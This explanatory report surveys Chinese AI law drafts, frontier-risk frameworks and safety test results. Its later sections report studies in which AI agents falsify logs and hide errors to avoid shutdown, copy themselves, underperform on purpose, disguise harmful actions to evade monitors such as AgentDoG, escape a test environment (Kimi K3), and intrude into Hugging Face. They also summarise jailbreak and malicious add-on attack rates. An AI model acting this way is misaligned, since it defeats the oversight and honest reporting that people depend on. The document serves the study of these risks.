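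The CASS model law, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), goes furthest in requiring permission, since developers would need a permit for any activity on its negative list. The first version would also create a national AI office, require human control, and require foundation model developers to publish social responsibility reports, as a DigiChina forum on the draft explains. The second version combines the negative list with a record-keeping system, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). A permit requirement lets the state block an activity before it harms anyone. But officials have to decide in advance what belongs on the list, and developers often find out what a model can do only after training it.

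*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) would instead give developers of "critical AI" extra duties. This category includes AI used in critical infrastructure, as well as foundation models that reach a certain level of "compute, parameters, and scale of use". The draft gives no figures for these thresholds. If a model had to reach all three, one used by only 30 researchers would fall outside the category, however capable it was.

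Developers of critical AI would have to set up a security team, appoint a responsible person whose contact details are public, and assess risks at least once a year. Regulators would conduct random inspections and emergency drills. A licence would be needed only where another law or administrative regulation required one.

Article 77 of the draft is the most relevant to loss of control. It requires developers of "general AI" to use "value alignment" and other techniques, to test their systems regularly according to risk and capability, and to report the results. The drafters define general AI as AI with broad cognitive abilities that people can apply in many fields, so current chatbots may already qualify. But Article 77 sets no minimum result for these tests, and a separate article on assessments before launch lists bias and the public interest but not weapons or deception.

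The Nanjing draft is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the others. Its banned uses include terrorism, harm to national security and large-scale unlawful surveillance, according to AI Safety in China. Its high-risk class covers AI that affects people's lives or runs critical infrastructure, as well as systems that may cause systemic risk through abilities such as "social mobilization" or automated decision-making. The last criterion is based on what a system can do, but the abilities listed have more to do with information and society than with biology or self-replication.

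Chen Kun, the lead author, wants three more laws alongside the basic law, on regulating risk, promoting innovation, and the government's own use of AI. Detailed rules on licences or shutdown would presumably go into the risk law, so the basic law would do little about extreme risk until the legislature passed the risk law as well.

#### Stopping a dangerous system

Under Zhang and colleagues' draft, developers and providers of critical AI must have an emergency plan and activate it when an incident occurs. They "may" interrupt the system's operation when necessary, but the draft does not explicitly require them to do so or to build a reliable off switch. If they do interrupt it, they must resume operation promptly once the risk is gone. Another article lets the authorities hand a data centre over to a new operator if serious risks arise, but its purpose is to keep the data centre running.

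Regulators could suspend a company's business after a serious violation, but not if the company had obeyed every rule and still produced an uncontrollable model. Zhou's proposed "safety valve" would cover this case by letting the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of a particular high-risk technology. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou sees this as a further step after a comprehensive law and wants strict conditions to prevent abuse. The conditions would also have to allow action on early evidence.

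#### Who pays for the damage

Zhang and colleagues would make an ordinary AI provider pay for harm if it had failed to meet its legal obligations. For critical AI, they would reverse the burden of proof, so the provider would have to show it was not at fault. This would help victims, who can seldom find out how a company trained or tested its model. Victims could also claim punitive damages in serious cases where someone knew of a significant danger and did nothing. Fines for serious violations could reach 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

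Liability works best for harm that a company can afford to pay for. No AI company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, and since damage of ten times a developer's assets would already bankrupt it, the developer has little financial reason to care if the damage is 1,000 times its assets instead. Compulsory insurance might help, since insurers would check their customers' precautions, but the draft only encourages companies to buy it.

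Courts are applying existing law to AI. Merits & Tree's January 2026 digest lists China's first lawsuit over harm from a chatbot's "hallucination" and the appeal in the country's first criminal case against an AI provider over pornography. According to the firm, the rules on AI companions don't let providers reduce their own responsibility by blaming the machine's "autonomous behaviour", a defence that may come up more often as AI becomes more autonomous.

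#### Open source and research

Zhang and colleagues exempt scientific research and "free and open-source AI" from their whole draft law. If a company sold online access to a model that can help design a dangerous virus, and ignored signs that a customer was using it illegally, the company would share liability for the damage. If it instead published the model for free and a stranger removed the safeguards, the law would not apply to the company, although it could no longer stop anyone from using the model. Even if the company charged for the open model and so lost the general exemption, a separate clause would spare it from sharing liability for what others did with the model.

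The exemptions spare students, small developers and ordinary scientists the heavy burden of annual assessments, but they are much harder to justify for the most capable models. Zhang and Zhou seem to have come closer to this view since 2024. In the *Science* article, they and their co-authors acknowledge that misuse of open-source models could create "extreme risks" and suggest "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. A law could follow this advice by keeping the exemptions only for models below a capability threshold.

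The research exemption would also leave regulators with little information about what happens inside laboratories. One expert proposal gained protections for whistleblowers in 2025, according to AI Safety in China. These could be a valuable safeguard against severe risks, since a laboratory's staff may be the only people who know that a model has failed a test.

### Where the official law stands

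The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work on an AI law, but later legislative plans were vaguer. According to AI Safety in China, Zhang Linghan argued that the effort had not stalled and that the government was turning from a single new law to changes across the legal system.

The official wording became firmer again in 2026:

- **March:** Justice Minister He Rong said the government would speed up research on legislation in AI and other fields.
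- **May:** The State Council's annual plan called for faster progress on "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. The legislature's plan told the bodies responsible to get on with research and drafting, but said it would review a bill only as circumstances allowed.
- **July:** Jiang Yi, spokesperson for the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on an "AI law", as the *Hong Kong Economic Journal* reported.
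- **August:** Sun Xiaobo of the Foreign Ministry told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation.
- **November:** Wang Ruomeng, another planning official, called for faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, and for safety standards covering AI's whole life cycle.

Sun's statement was more cautious than Jiang's, because research can continue for years without producing a bill. After Wang's remarks in November, Caixin noted that China still had no national AI law. None of these officials gave a deadline. Jiang and Wang work for the agency that plans China's economic growth. In TMTPost's account, Jiang mentioned the law last, after faster innovation, wider use of AI and support for new companies. A comprehensive law may therefore be as much about data, computing power and investment as about safety.

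### One law or many?

Support for an AI law was already the mainstream view among Chinese legal scholars in 2024, according to the editors' introduction to a symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues (2024), although the scholars disagreed about its aims and structure. Zhou makes the fullest case that a law is urgent. He says the current mix of principles, sector rules and low-level regulations is badly coordinated, weakly implemented and unclear about who has authority. He rejects developing AI first and regulating it later, because AI's risks are systemic, and thinks a law would give China more influence over global rules. Wang Yi (2026), also of CASS, adds that scattered rules leave some problems uncovered and regulate others twice.

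Zhi Zhenfeng, also a CASS legal scholar, prefers to start with separate rules for each field. In a *Legal Daily* (2026) interview, he argues that uses of AI differ so much that a law covering all of them could end up as empty principles. Small, quick rules have already dealt with problems such as the misuse of facial recognition. Court cases and local laws can then show the legislature what works. Hangzhou, for example, has drafted a local regulation that promotes the AI industry and includes risk assessment and emergency response. Zhi would move to a national law once officials better understand the technology, its uses and the existing rules. Two state media articles in April 2026 went further, calling a systematic law "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

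Fear of loss of control is part of the dispute. An essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* (2026) warns that "risk anxiety" leads people to treat present harms and distant dangers as if they would all arrive together. It recommends matching rules to a system's abilities and tasks instead of basing a law on a list of risks. This is a good argument against giving every chatbot the same duties as a frontier model, but it also supports strict rules for the few systems with dangerous abilities.

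The gradual approach makes sense for harms that belong to one field and happen often enough to learn from. Zhang Linghan's example is driver assistance, which the legislature could cover by revising the road traffic law. A general-purpose model that could help with weapons research or copy itself belongs to no single field, so each ministry could leave its regulation to another. Courts and local governments also cannot learn by trial and error when a disaster is irreversible.

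The legislature could close this gap without a comprehensive law by adding a few articles to an existing statute. The articles would require tests of the most capable models, including unreleased ones, and name an authority that could order a halt. This would avoid most of the disputes over copyright, data and industrial policy that could delay a larger law. Zhi already wants to move algorithm registration and safety assessments from departmental regulations into higher-ranking law, so even a supporter of gradual legislation might accept part of this change.

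## What technical safeguards do Chinese researchers propose, and what do their tests find?

Chinese researchers are working on reliable tests for the most capable models and on a rule for which results should stop a project. A law requiring such tests would need both. A Concordia AI database lists more than 700 technical safety papers that Chinese authors published between April 2023 and November 2025, according to AI Safety in China. However, CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, observed in late 2025 that foreign tests emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

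Shanghai AI Laboratory has done the most to change this. In 2025, the lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for developers that is unrelated to TC260's Framework despite the similar name. In February 2026, Zeng Yi and others in Beijing published *ForesightSafety Bench*, a set of frontier risk tests (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

### Red lines and yellow lines

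The Shanghai guide sorts risks into four domains by the source of the threat. The table is based on the laboratory's web page on the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*.

| Domain | Source of the threat |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious people outside the company |
| Loss of control | A model's tendency to undermine human control |
| Accidents | Operators' mistakes, or a model's misjudgments, in safety-critical infrastructure |
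| Systemic risks | A poor fit between AI and social, economic and legal institutions |

Loss of control here means AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". It can be active, when systems resist people, or passive, when people gradually stop supervising the systems. This definition is much narrower than the one in the CISS glossary, and the guide classifies help with weapons as misuse.

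Within these domains, the guide uses two kinds of threshold. A red line is an outcome that society cannot tolerate. A yellow line is an early warning, usually a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome. To draw the lines, assessors consider the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. Suppose, for example, that the red line is a deliberately started epidemic. It might result from an unmonitored chatbot (the environment), a resentful biology graduate (the source) and a model's ability to correct failed laboratory procedures (the capability). A model with that ability would cross the yellow line even if no one had yet been harmed.

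Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) explains what follows from each result. A model that crosses neither line is in the green zone, and its developer may release it normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger safeguards and must control who can use the model. In the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. This is stricter than TC260's draft grading procedure, in which even the highest grade doesn't stop a project.

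The approach also works better for the dangerous chemistry model that only 30 laboratory staff can use. The Shanghai zones are based largely on tests of what a model can do, so a model could enter the yellow zone even if it had no customers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds similar capability thresholds in some companies' safety frameworks. But the Shanghai method relies on models reaching the yellow line well before the red one. If a model's abilities jumped between two rounds of testing, it could cross both lines at once.

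The guide's current version, 2.0, sets specific red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion guide for models that anyone can download. The companion guide adds a fourth dimension to the analysis, societal resilience. For example, a country that can detect an outbreak quickly and distribute vaccines has less to fear from the same model than one that cannot.

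No Chinese regulator requires companies to use these zones. The zones could plausibly enter standards, though, because Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, and Concordia AI has joined the group.

### The AI-45° law

The laboratory's guiding principle, the "AI-45° law", is that safety should advance in step with capability. The name refers to the 45-degree line that equal progress on both would follow on a graph of safety against capability. In July 2025, the laboratory published SafeWork-R1, a model it developed on this principle.

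The "law" is a goal that developers can miss, and it is less exact than it sounds. Safety and capability have no common unit, so anyone can move a model onto the line by changing the scale of the graph. However, capability scores that keep rising while safety scores stay flat would clearly violate the law on any scale. Concordia AI's monitoring, described below, has found this pattern.

### The laboratory's tests

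In July 2025, the laboratory tested 18 models, including several from DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The laboratory ran some of its general capability tests on Inspect, free software from Britain's AI safety institute.

| Area | What the testers looked for | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Solving hacking exercises and attacking systems unaided | No model crossed the yellow line |
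| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, refusals, fixing laboratory procedures | Most models might be yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, underperforming on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal while developing AI | No model crossed the yellow line |
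| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone |

Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer. The laboratory did not assign a zone for collusion, because that risk depends on more than what one model can do.

No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not say whether most models had crossed the yellow line in biology and chemistry, where the consequences are perhaps gravest. It wanted detailed threat modelling before drawing a firmer conclusion. A cautious developer would treat an unresolved result as yellow in the meantime. The tests would also understate the risk from any model that underperformed on purpose. Newer models tended to have lower safety scores than older ones on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

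Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published the next edition, version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in February. They tested 13 models available by the end of January, eight of them Chinese. They updated five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion as well as biology and chemistry, where the 2025 result most needed following up. Their summary does not place the new models in zones, which makes the two editions hard to compare.

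Liu and colleagues found that mixing 1–5% flawed data into a model's training was enough to make it dishonest on unrelated subjects. Reducing the share of flawed data improved honesty only slightly. The standard used for registration allows up to 4% bad items in a hand-checked sample. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the standard counts illegal and unhealthy content, while the researchers used data chosen to teach bad behaviour, such as dishonesty, in a later stage of training. But the result suggests that a limit that works for offensive content could be far too loose for data that teaches bad behaviour.

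Liu and colleagues also studied agents that build up their own memory and tools as they work. Such an agent may remember an unsafe shortcut because it succeeded once, or reuse a malicious tool. Reminding the agent to be safe gave only superficial protection. Agents that spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe in these tests.

Newer reasoning models were much better at changing opinions than earlier models. Training models to resist manipulation reduced the shift in opinion by up to 62% without making them less capable in general. This would help when agents negotiate with one another, but it does not protect people talking to a persuasive chatbot.

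### Concordia AI's risk indices

The laboratory's occasional reports each describe the risks at one point in time. Since late 2025, Concordia AI has used its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to try to track how risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control change over time. The platform runs the same published tests on models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Some tests measure what a model can do, and others measure safety, for example by counting how often a model refuses harmful requests. Concordia AI uses the results to calculate a Capability Score, a Safety Score and a Risk Index, which is highest for capable models with weak safeguards.

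The table shows the results of the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, from Concordia AI's *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*.

| Domain | Rise in the highest Risk Index in a year | One of the tests behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% | The best score for exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| Biological risks | 38% | Four models beat human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures |
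| Chemical risks | 17% | Only 30% of models refused more than 80% of harmful questions |
| Loss of control | 50% | Only four models scored above 80 for honesty, and 30% scored below 50 |

The percentages track the highest index that any model has reached so far, so they can never fall, and a single developer can raise them even while all the others improve. Results varied widely by company. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. Risk rose and then fell in three of the domains for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models. It rose steeply in biology for Tencent's Hunyuan and in loss of control for xAI's Grok. Open-weight models were on average about as safe as closed ones.

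Reasoning models scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety, the pattern the AI-45° law is supposed to rule out. Safeguards were weakest in biology. On one test, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

An index is useful for comparing models that took the same tests, and developers can use it to see that they are falling behind. It does not measure the probability of a disaster, so a 50% rise in the index doesn't mean that loss of control has become 50% more likely. The loss-of-control figure relies on honesty as an early sign, on the reasonable theory that a dishonest model may mislead people about its abilities and intentions. But an honest agent with too much access could still do great damage by mistake, and a chatbot without access to any tools can't escape even if it is dishonest.

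In May 2026, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety "stagnates". This is probably because developers can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, and can count the refusals, but have no equally direct way to train it to be honest when it appears to be unmonitored. On 12 August, the newsletter seemed to point in a different direction, reporting that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

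Both findings can be true, because an index can rise even as refusals improve, if capability grows faster. It can also rise several-fold after a fairly small change in safety. Suppose an index multiplies a model's capability score by the share of harmful requests it answers. A model with a capability score of 80 that answers 5% of these requests gets 4 (80 × 0.05). If its successor is equally capable but answers 20%, the index is 16 (80 × 0.20). The index has quadrupled, although the model still refuses four requests in five. That increase hardly matters if the requests are for insults, but it does if they are for a virus.

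Concordia AI had also launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, less than a month before the August announcement. New tests or a new scoring method could explain part of the rise. The best check is to score older models by the new method and see whether the increase remains.

### Help with cyberattacks

CAICT's November 2025 tests of coding models are the clearest measurements of misuse that a Chinese state institute has made. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT tested 15 open-source models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated one as "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

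The detailed results are more worrying than the ratings. When non-experts described what they wanted in ordinary language, they got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. The models resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose. When testers used more advanced tricks to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of requests. A model with these results could still pass the refusal test used for registration, because most of its questions are about other subjects. CAICT's overall ratings also combine misuse with ordinary faults such as buggy code, so a "medium" rating doesn't show which is the problem.

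Besides writing attack code, an intruder has to find a weak computer, get past its defences and move through the network. PACEbench, a set of tests by Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions, tries to reproduce these conditions. Some computers in its simulated networks have no known flaw, some attacks require several steps in the right order, and some systems have real firewalls. Seven models managed some attacks on a single flaw but did much worse on larger networks, and none got past the firewalls. The researchers concluded in 2025 that AI did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks.

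That conclusion did not last. In the February 2026 edition, Liu and colleagues expanded PACEbench to 32 environments. In separate hacking exercises, they found that models still failed at long plans and seldom recovered from their mistakes. By September, however, TC260 was reporting repeated successes in simulated multi-step attacks. PACEbench is still useful if testers run it on every new model, because it can show when a defence has stopped working.

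Liu and colleagues also used models for defence. In their "Red Team vs. Blue Team" method, one model attacks a system and another repairs the flaws that the attack reveals, over several rounds. The method made repairs more successful. Companies could use it before they release software, but attackers can also use the attack step to find flaws.

### Copying itself

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that an open model from Meta had created a working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and one from Alibaba in 90%. The study attracted attention because a system that can copy itself is harder to shut down. But the researchers had told the models to do it, on a computer that already held the models' files. They showed that fairly small models could copy themselves, but left open whether a model would ever do so unprompted.

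In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a 2025 paper summarized by AI Safety in China, Shanghai AI Laboratory researchers tested whether AI agents would copy themselves while doing ordinary jobs in which copying might seem helpful. In one scenario, a surge in demand overloads the system the agent is looking after. In another, the agent's own computing resources shrink. The researchers followed the agent through four stages: noticing that it needs to act, deciding to copy itself, making a working copy, and checking that the copy has solved the problem.

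More than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". The overload scenario needs careful interpretation, because human engineers also respond to heavy demand by starting more copies of a program. The agent's action is dangerous because nobody authorized it or can keep track of the copies. The four stages are useful for prevention, since a company that can't stop an agent from deciding to copy itself can still deny it the permissions to do so.

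The February 2026 tests added a harsher scenario, in which the agent has limited resources and people repeatedly threaten to shut it down. None of these experiments shows that a model could keep running for long outside a laboratory. A large model would have to find expensive chips, keep paying for them or steal access, and avoid detection. This is hard today, though less so for small models, and it will get easier as more companies give agents payment accounts and access to cloud computing.

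### Agents that put the task first

In an early 2026 paper described by AI Safety in China, researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested what agents do when they can finish a task only by breaking the rules. Eight of ten frontier models misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. China Mobile is also leading work on the planned mandatory standard for agents, so its researchers' results could influence what inspectors test.

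The researchers identified two triggers for misconduct. Agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors to keep running, and agents that served a particular person or company bent the rules in that client's favour. Models with better reasoning were no safer, because although they deceived people less often, they broke rules openly and gave reasons for it. The testers designed the dilemmas so that the honest choice meant failing, so 65% is not the rate of misconduct in everyday work. The tests do show that training agents to be helpful can conflict with training them to be safe.

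A Fudan team around Yang Min found a different pattern with AutoControl Arena, a tool that builds tests automatically. It uses real code for files, databases and other things that must stay consistent, and a language model improvises the rest, such as conversations. In these tests, weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger agents disguised harmful actions as legitimate ones. The two papers differ on whether more capable agents become more deceptive or more blatant. The answer may depend on how much an agent gains in a given test by hiding what it does, so an inspector would need to check for both disguised and open harm.

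Chinese researchers have proposed two main kinds of protection. AgentDoG, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a separate model that monitors an agent and identifies where a risk came from, how the agent failed and what damage could follow. Its developers say that it diagnoses failures better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, although its versions have only 4 to 8 billion parameters. They released it openly, so small companies could afford to use it. AIR, from Tianjin University, handles incidents after they begin. It detects a failure, guides the agent through containing and repairing it, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. Its success rates for detecting and repairing failures each exceeded 90%.

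AIR should work well for honest mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder. It is a poor defence against an agent that is hiding something, because the agent carries out the repairs with its own tools. The AgentDoG monitor is more independent, but an agent that makes harmful steps look routine may evade it too. SkillJect tested a similar disguise by hiding malicious code in add-ons for coding agents, beside harmless-looking instructions. These attacks succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 11% for plain malicious instructions.

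Some of this research may reach national standards fairly soon. In spring 2026, TC260 published a 90-page study of AI agents. The study identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, including one on security testing. It deals mostly with data leaks, misused tools and failures that spread between systems, but it also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

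### Proteins and hazardous knowledge

Some AI models are built specifically for biology. A protein model learns from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text, and can propose new proteins. This helps researchers design medicines, but it could also help someone design a toxin.

In *SafeProtein*, researchers from Peking University, Stanford and other universities tested two well-known protein models, ESM3 and DPLM2. They tried to make the models produce 429 toxins and viral proteins with experimentally confirmed effects, despite the safety filters. Their attacks succeeded up to 70% of the time, AI Safety in China reports. The finding matters mainly as evidence that the filters are weak, because a filter that misses a known toxin is unlikely to catch a new one. The known sequences may already be in public databases, and generating one is still far from making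 and spreading the toxin.

Zhejiang University researchers built a large database that links harmful and safe proteins by their biological properties, and used it to steer three models towards generating safe proteins. The models became safer and stayed useful. The method is limited by the quality of the database, and the researchers did not test it on the models that the SafeProtein group attacked, so it is unclear how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

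For ordinary language models, two groups have worked on the harder problem of keeping a model safe when strangers can download and retrain it. A team at South China University of Technology teaches a model to answer dangerous questions with something harmless and irrelevant. Asked how to build a bomb, it might explain how to make coffee. If an attacker retrains the model to stop doing this, it also loses its general ability to follow instructions, which makes it much less useful to the attacker. The defence outperformed others on several tests.

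Researchers at Peking University and Tsinghua try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most "unlearning" methods only suppress an answer, and a little retraining can bring it back. The researchers' method changes the model's internal calculations in a way that is meant to be irreversible. It worked better than earlier methods in tests on school-level science and on a standard set of questions about hazardous knowledge.

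Removing knowledge from a trained model would be a stronger safeguard than following TC260's advice to keep weapons data out of training, because a developer could do it after finding out what the model knows. But it only protects against someone recovering the removed knowledge, and an attacker who has the relevant scientific papers can teach it to the model again.

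## How do Chinese developers and regulators handle powerful open-weight models?

Protection against retraining matters a lot in China because many of its leading developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. On 16 July 2026, China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Tsinghua CISS calls it the world's largest open-weight model to date. Within a day, it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

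The next day, Xi told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech, he asked for measures against loss of control. These aims conflict only once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, because nobody can withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

### Why companies publish their best models

American policy is part of the reason Chinese developers release open-weight models. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes two shocks in late 2022. The US restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chinese developers had to catch up using fewer chips. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that a company short of chips struggles to serve millions of users while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, users can run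 the model on their own computers. Start-ups also learned from DeepSeek's success that an open release could help them attract investors and staff.

The commercial case for open models is weaker than it looks, because a free model earns nothing directly. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that, according to Moonshot technicians, the company's research team favoured open source while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. ByteDance publishes some of its models and keeps others closed. Chinese companies could therefore become less open for commercial reasons, even if no one decides that openness is unsafe.

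The government has its own reasons to support open models. They bring Chinese technical standards to developing countries and help widen the market for Chinese AI chips, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. A guest on the Trivium China Podcast said people in China had hoped for 15 years to build an alternative to American technology that would become popular abroad.

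Open-weight models also give foreign users some independence. In June 2026, US export controls temporarily blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models. A hospital or start-up that had downloaded a Chinese model could not have lost access to it that way.

The safety argument for open weights is that defenders can inspect a model, adapt it and run it on confidential data. The best example is Hugging Face's response to the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Hugging Face investigated the intrusion with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after the safeguards on American models stopped them from helping. But a closed model could have done the same job if its developer had given trusted security teams a version with fewer restrictions, so the incident is also an argument for better access to closed models.

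### What a developer gives up

Khawam (2026) emphasizes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a company loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. The third edition of the Framework raises the same problem. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* warns that open releases could spread dangerous capabilities widely to non-state actors, and describes Chinese companies' safety practices as much worse than American companies'.

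Concordia AI found that open-weight models are on average about as safe as closed ones, but it tested the models with their developers' safeguards in place, and an attacker would start by removing those. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found attackers already using open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government.

Chinese officials have not chosen between these arguments. The guest on the Trivium podcast described a state trying to balance how competitive Chinese models are, what they mean for cybersecurity, and whether they remain controllable. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理), which would treat some models more strictly than others. That would suit scholars such as Zhang Linghan and Zhou Hui, who want more caution about frontier models without restrictions on every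 open release.

The difficulty with tiers is deciding when a model belongs in the strictest one. A regulator that finds a problem with a closed chatbot can move it to a higher tier and order its developer to fix the problem, but an open model's tier has to be decided before publication. Two releases in summer 2026 show how Chinese companies handled this decision.

### GLM-5.3: a two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Customers could already use it through Z.ai's service. A few security partners got access in controlled environments while Z.ai tested the model and strengthened its safeguards.

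Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws but did not intend it to become so much better at exploiting them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The table shows Z.ai's own results on two tests. In CyberGym, a model finds flaws in source code and confirms them by triggering errors. In ExploitBench, it tries to attack protected software.

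| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | – | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.3 was therefore about as good as the best American models of the time at finding flaws, but well behind them at exploiting those flaws. Its ExploitBench score was more than double that of GLM-5.2. Z.ai had only trained the same underlying model further, so a regulator who judged models by their size would have missed the change.

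Z.ai presented the model as useful to defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

A delay helps defenders if they can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. Two weeks is enough for a well-staffed software project to fix a known bug, but many hospitals and small companies take much longer to install updates. The delay also doesn't protect against flaws that attackers discover later. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

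OpenAI and Anthropic chose a more lasting restriction by requiring organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August, in response to GLM-5.3, that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, but neither fact disproves his warning.

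Z.ai soon published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters compared with 753 billion for the full version, under the MIT licence. This licence lets people use and modify the model almost without conditions. Z.ai had yet to publish the full version's weights when DeepLearning.AI's article appeared. Publishing the smaller model first could be a sensible precaution if Z.ai had tested that model's hacking capabilities separately, since a smaller model is also cheaper for a criminal to run.

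The weakest part of Z.ai's plan was setting the release date in advance. Neither Axios nor DeepLearning.AI mentions a test result that would have led the company to keep the weights private. A review can improve safeguards on any schedule, but it can prevent a dangerous release only if the developer is willing to cancel it.

### Kimi K3: an escape after publication

In July, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks. It never ran arbitrary code on the target, which is the most severe outcome. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so in an average of 20 tasks. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, these results suggest that alarm about open models may exceed the threat.

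In August, however, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports. ExploitBench measures how well a model attacks protected software, whereas an escape shows that a model got past the limits of one particular environment. A model can therefore score poorly on a hacking test and still escape from its test environment.

The escape happened in a test and does not show that the model could survive or spread outside one. But Moonshot had released Kimi K3 a month earlier, so the company could change its own service and its next release but not the copies people had already downloaded.

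Moonshot later took some action against misuse. *AI Safety in China* reported on 29 October that Kimi "curbs cyber offense" (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026). Such limits can make attacks harder for people who use the company's service, but they would do less to prevent attacks that use downloaded copies. They also address what people ask the model to do, which is a separate problem from a model leaving its test environment.

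### What companies have promised

Several of these companies had made safety promises before their models became so capable. The December 2024 pledge on AI *anquan* is formally called the AI Safety Commitments, and its 17 signatories include Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. The AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT, launched it. According to Concordia AI, the companies agreed to:

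- fund dedicated safety teams
- test their models rigorously, including by simulating attacks
- protect their data, software and hardware
- be more transparent and allow outside oversight
- research frontier safety, especially for agents and robots

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) saw an opportunity for agreement at the Paris summit because these promises closely resembled those of Western companies. Colville's objection that the signatories' idea of *anquan* included political censorship applies to some of the pledges more than others. A "safety team" could spend all its time on banned content, but research on the safety of agents and robots is hard to interpret as censorship.

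The main weakness of the Chinese pledge is that it gives little guidance on when to stop. The international Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, put more emphasis on defining thresholds for unacceptable risk. Three Chinese companies signed the international commitments. CAICT pointed signatories of the Chinese pledge to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies on dangerous capabilities and encouraged them to share their own methods for evaluating risks. It also asked them to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, but the pledge includes no penalty for companies that don't reply.
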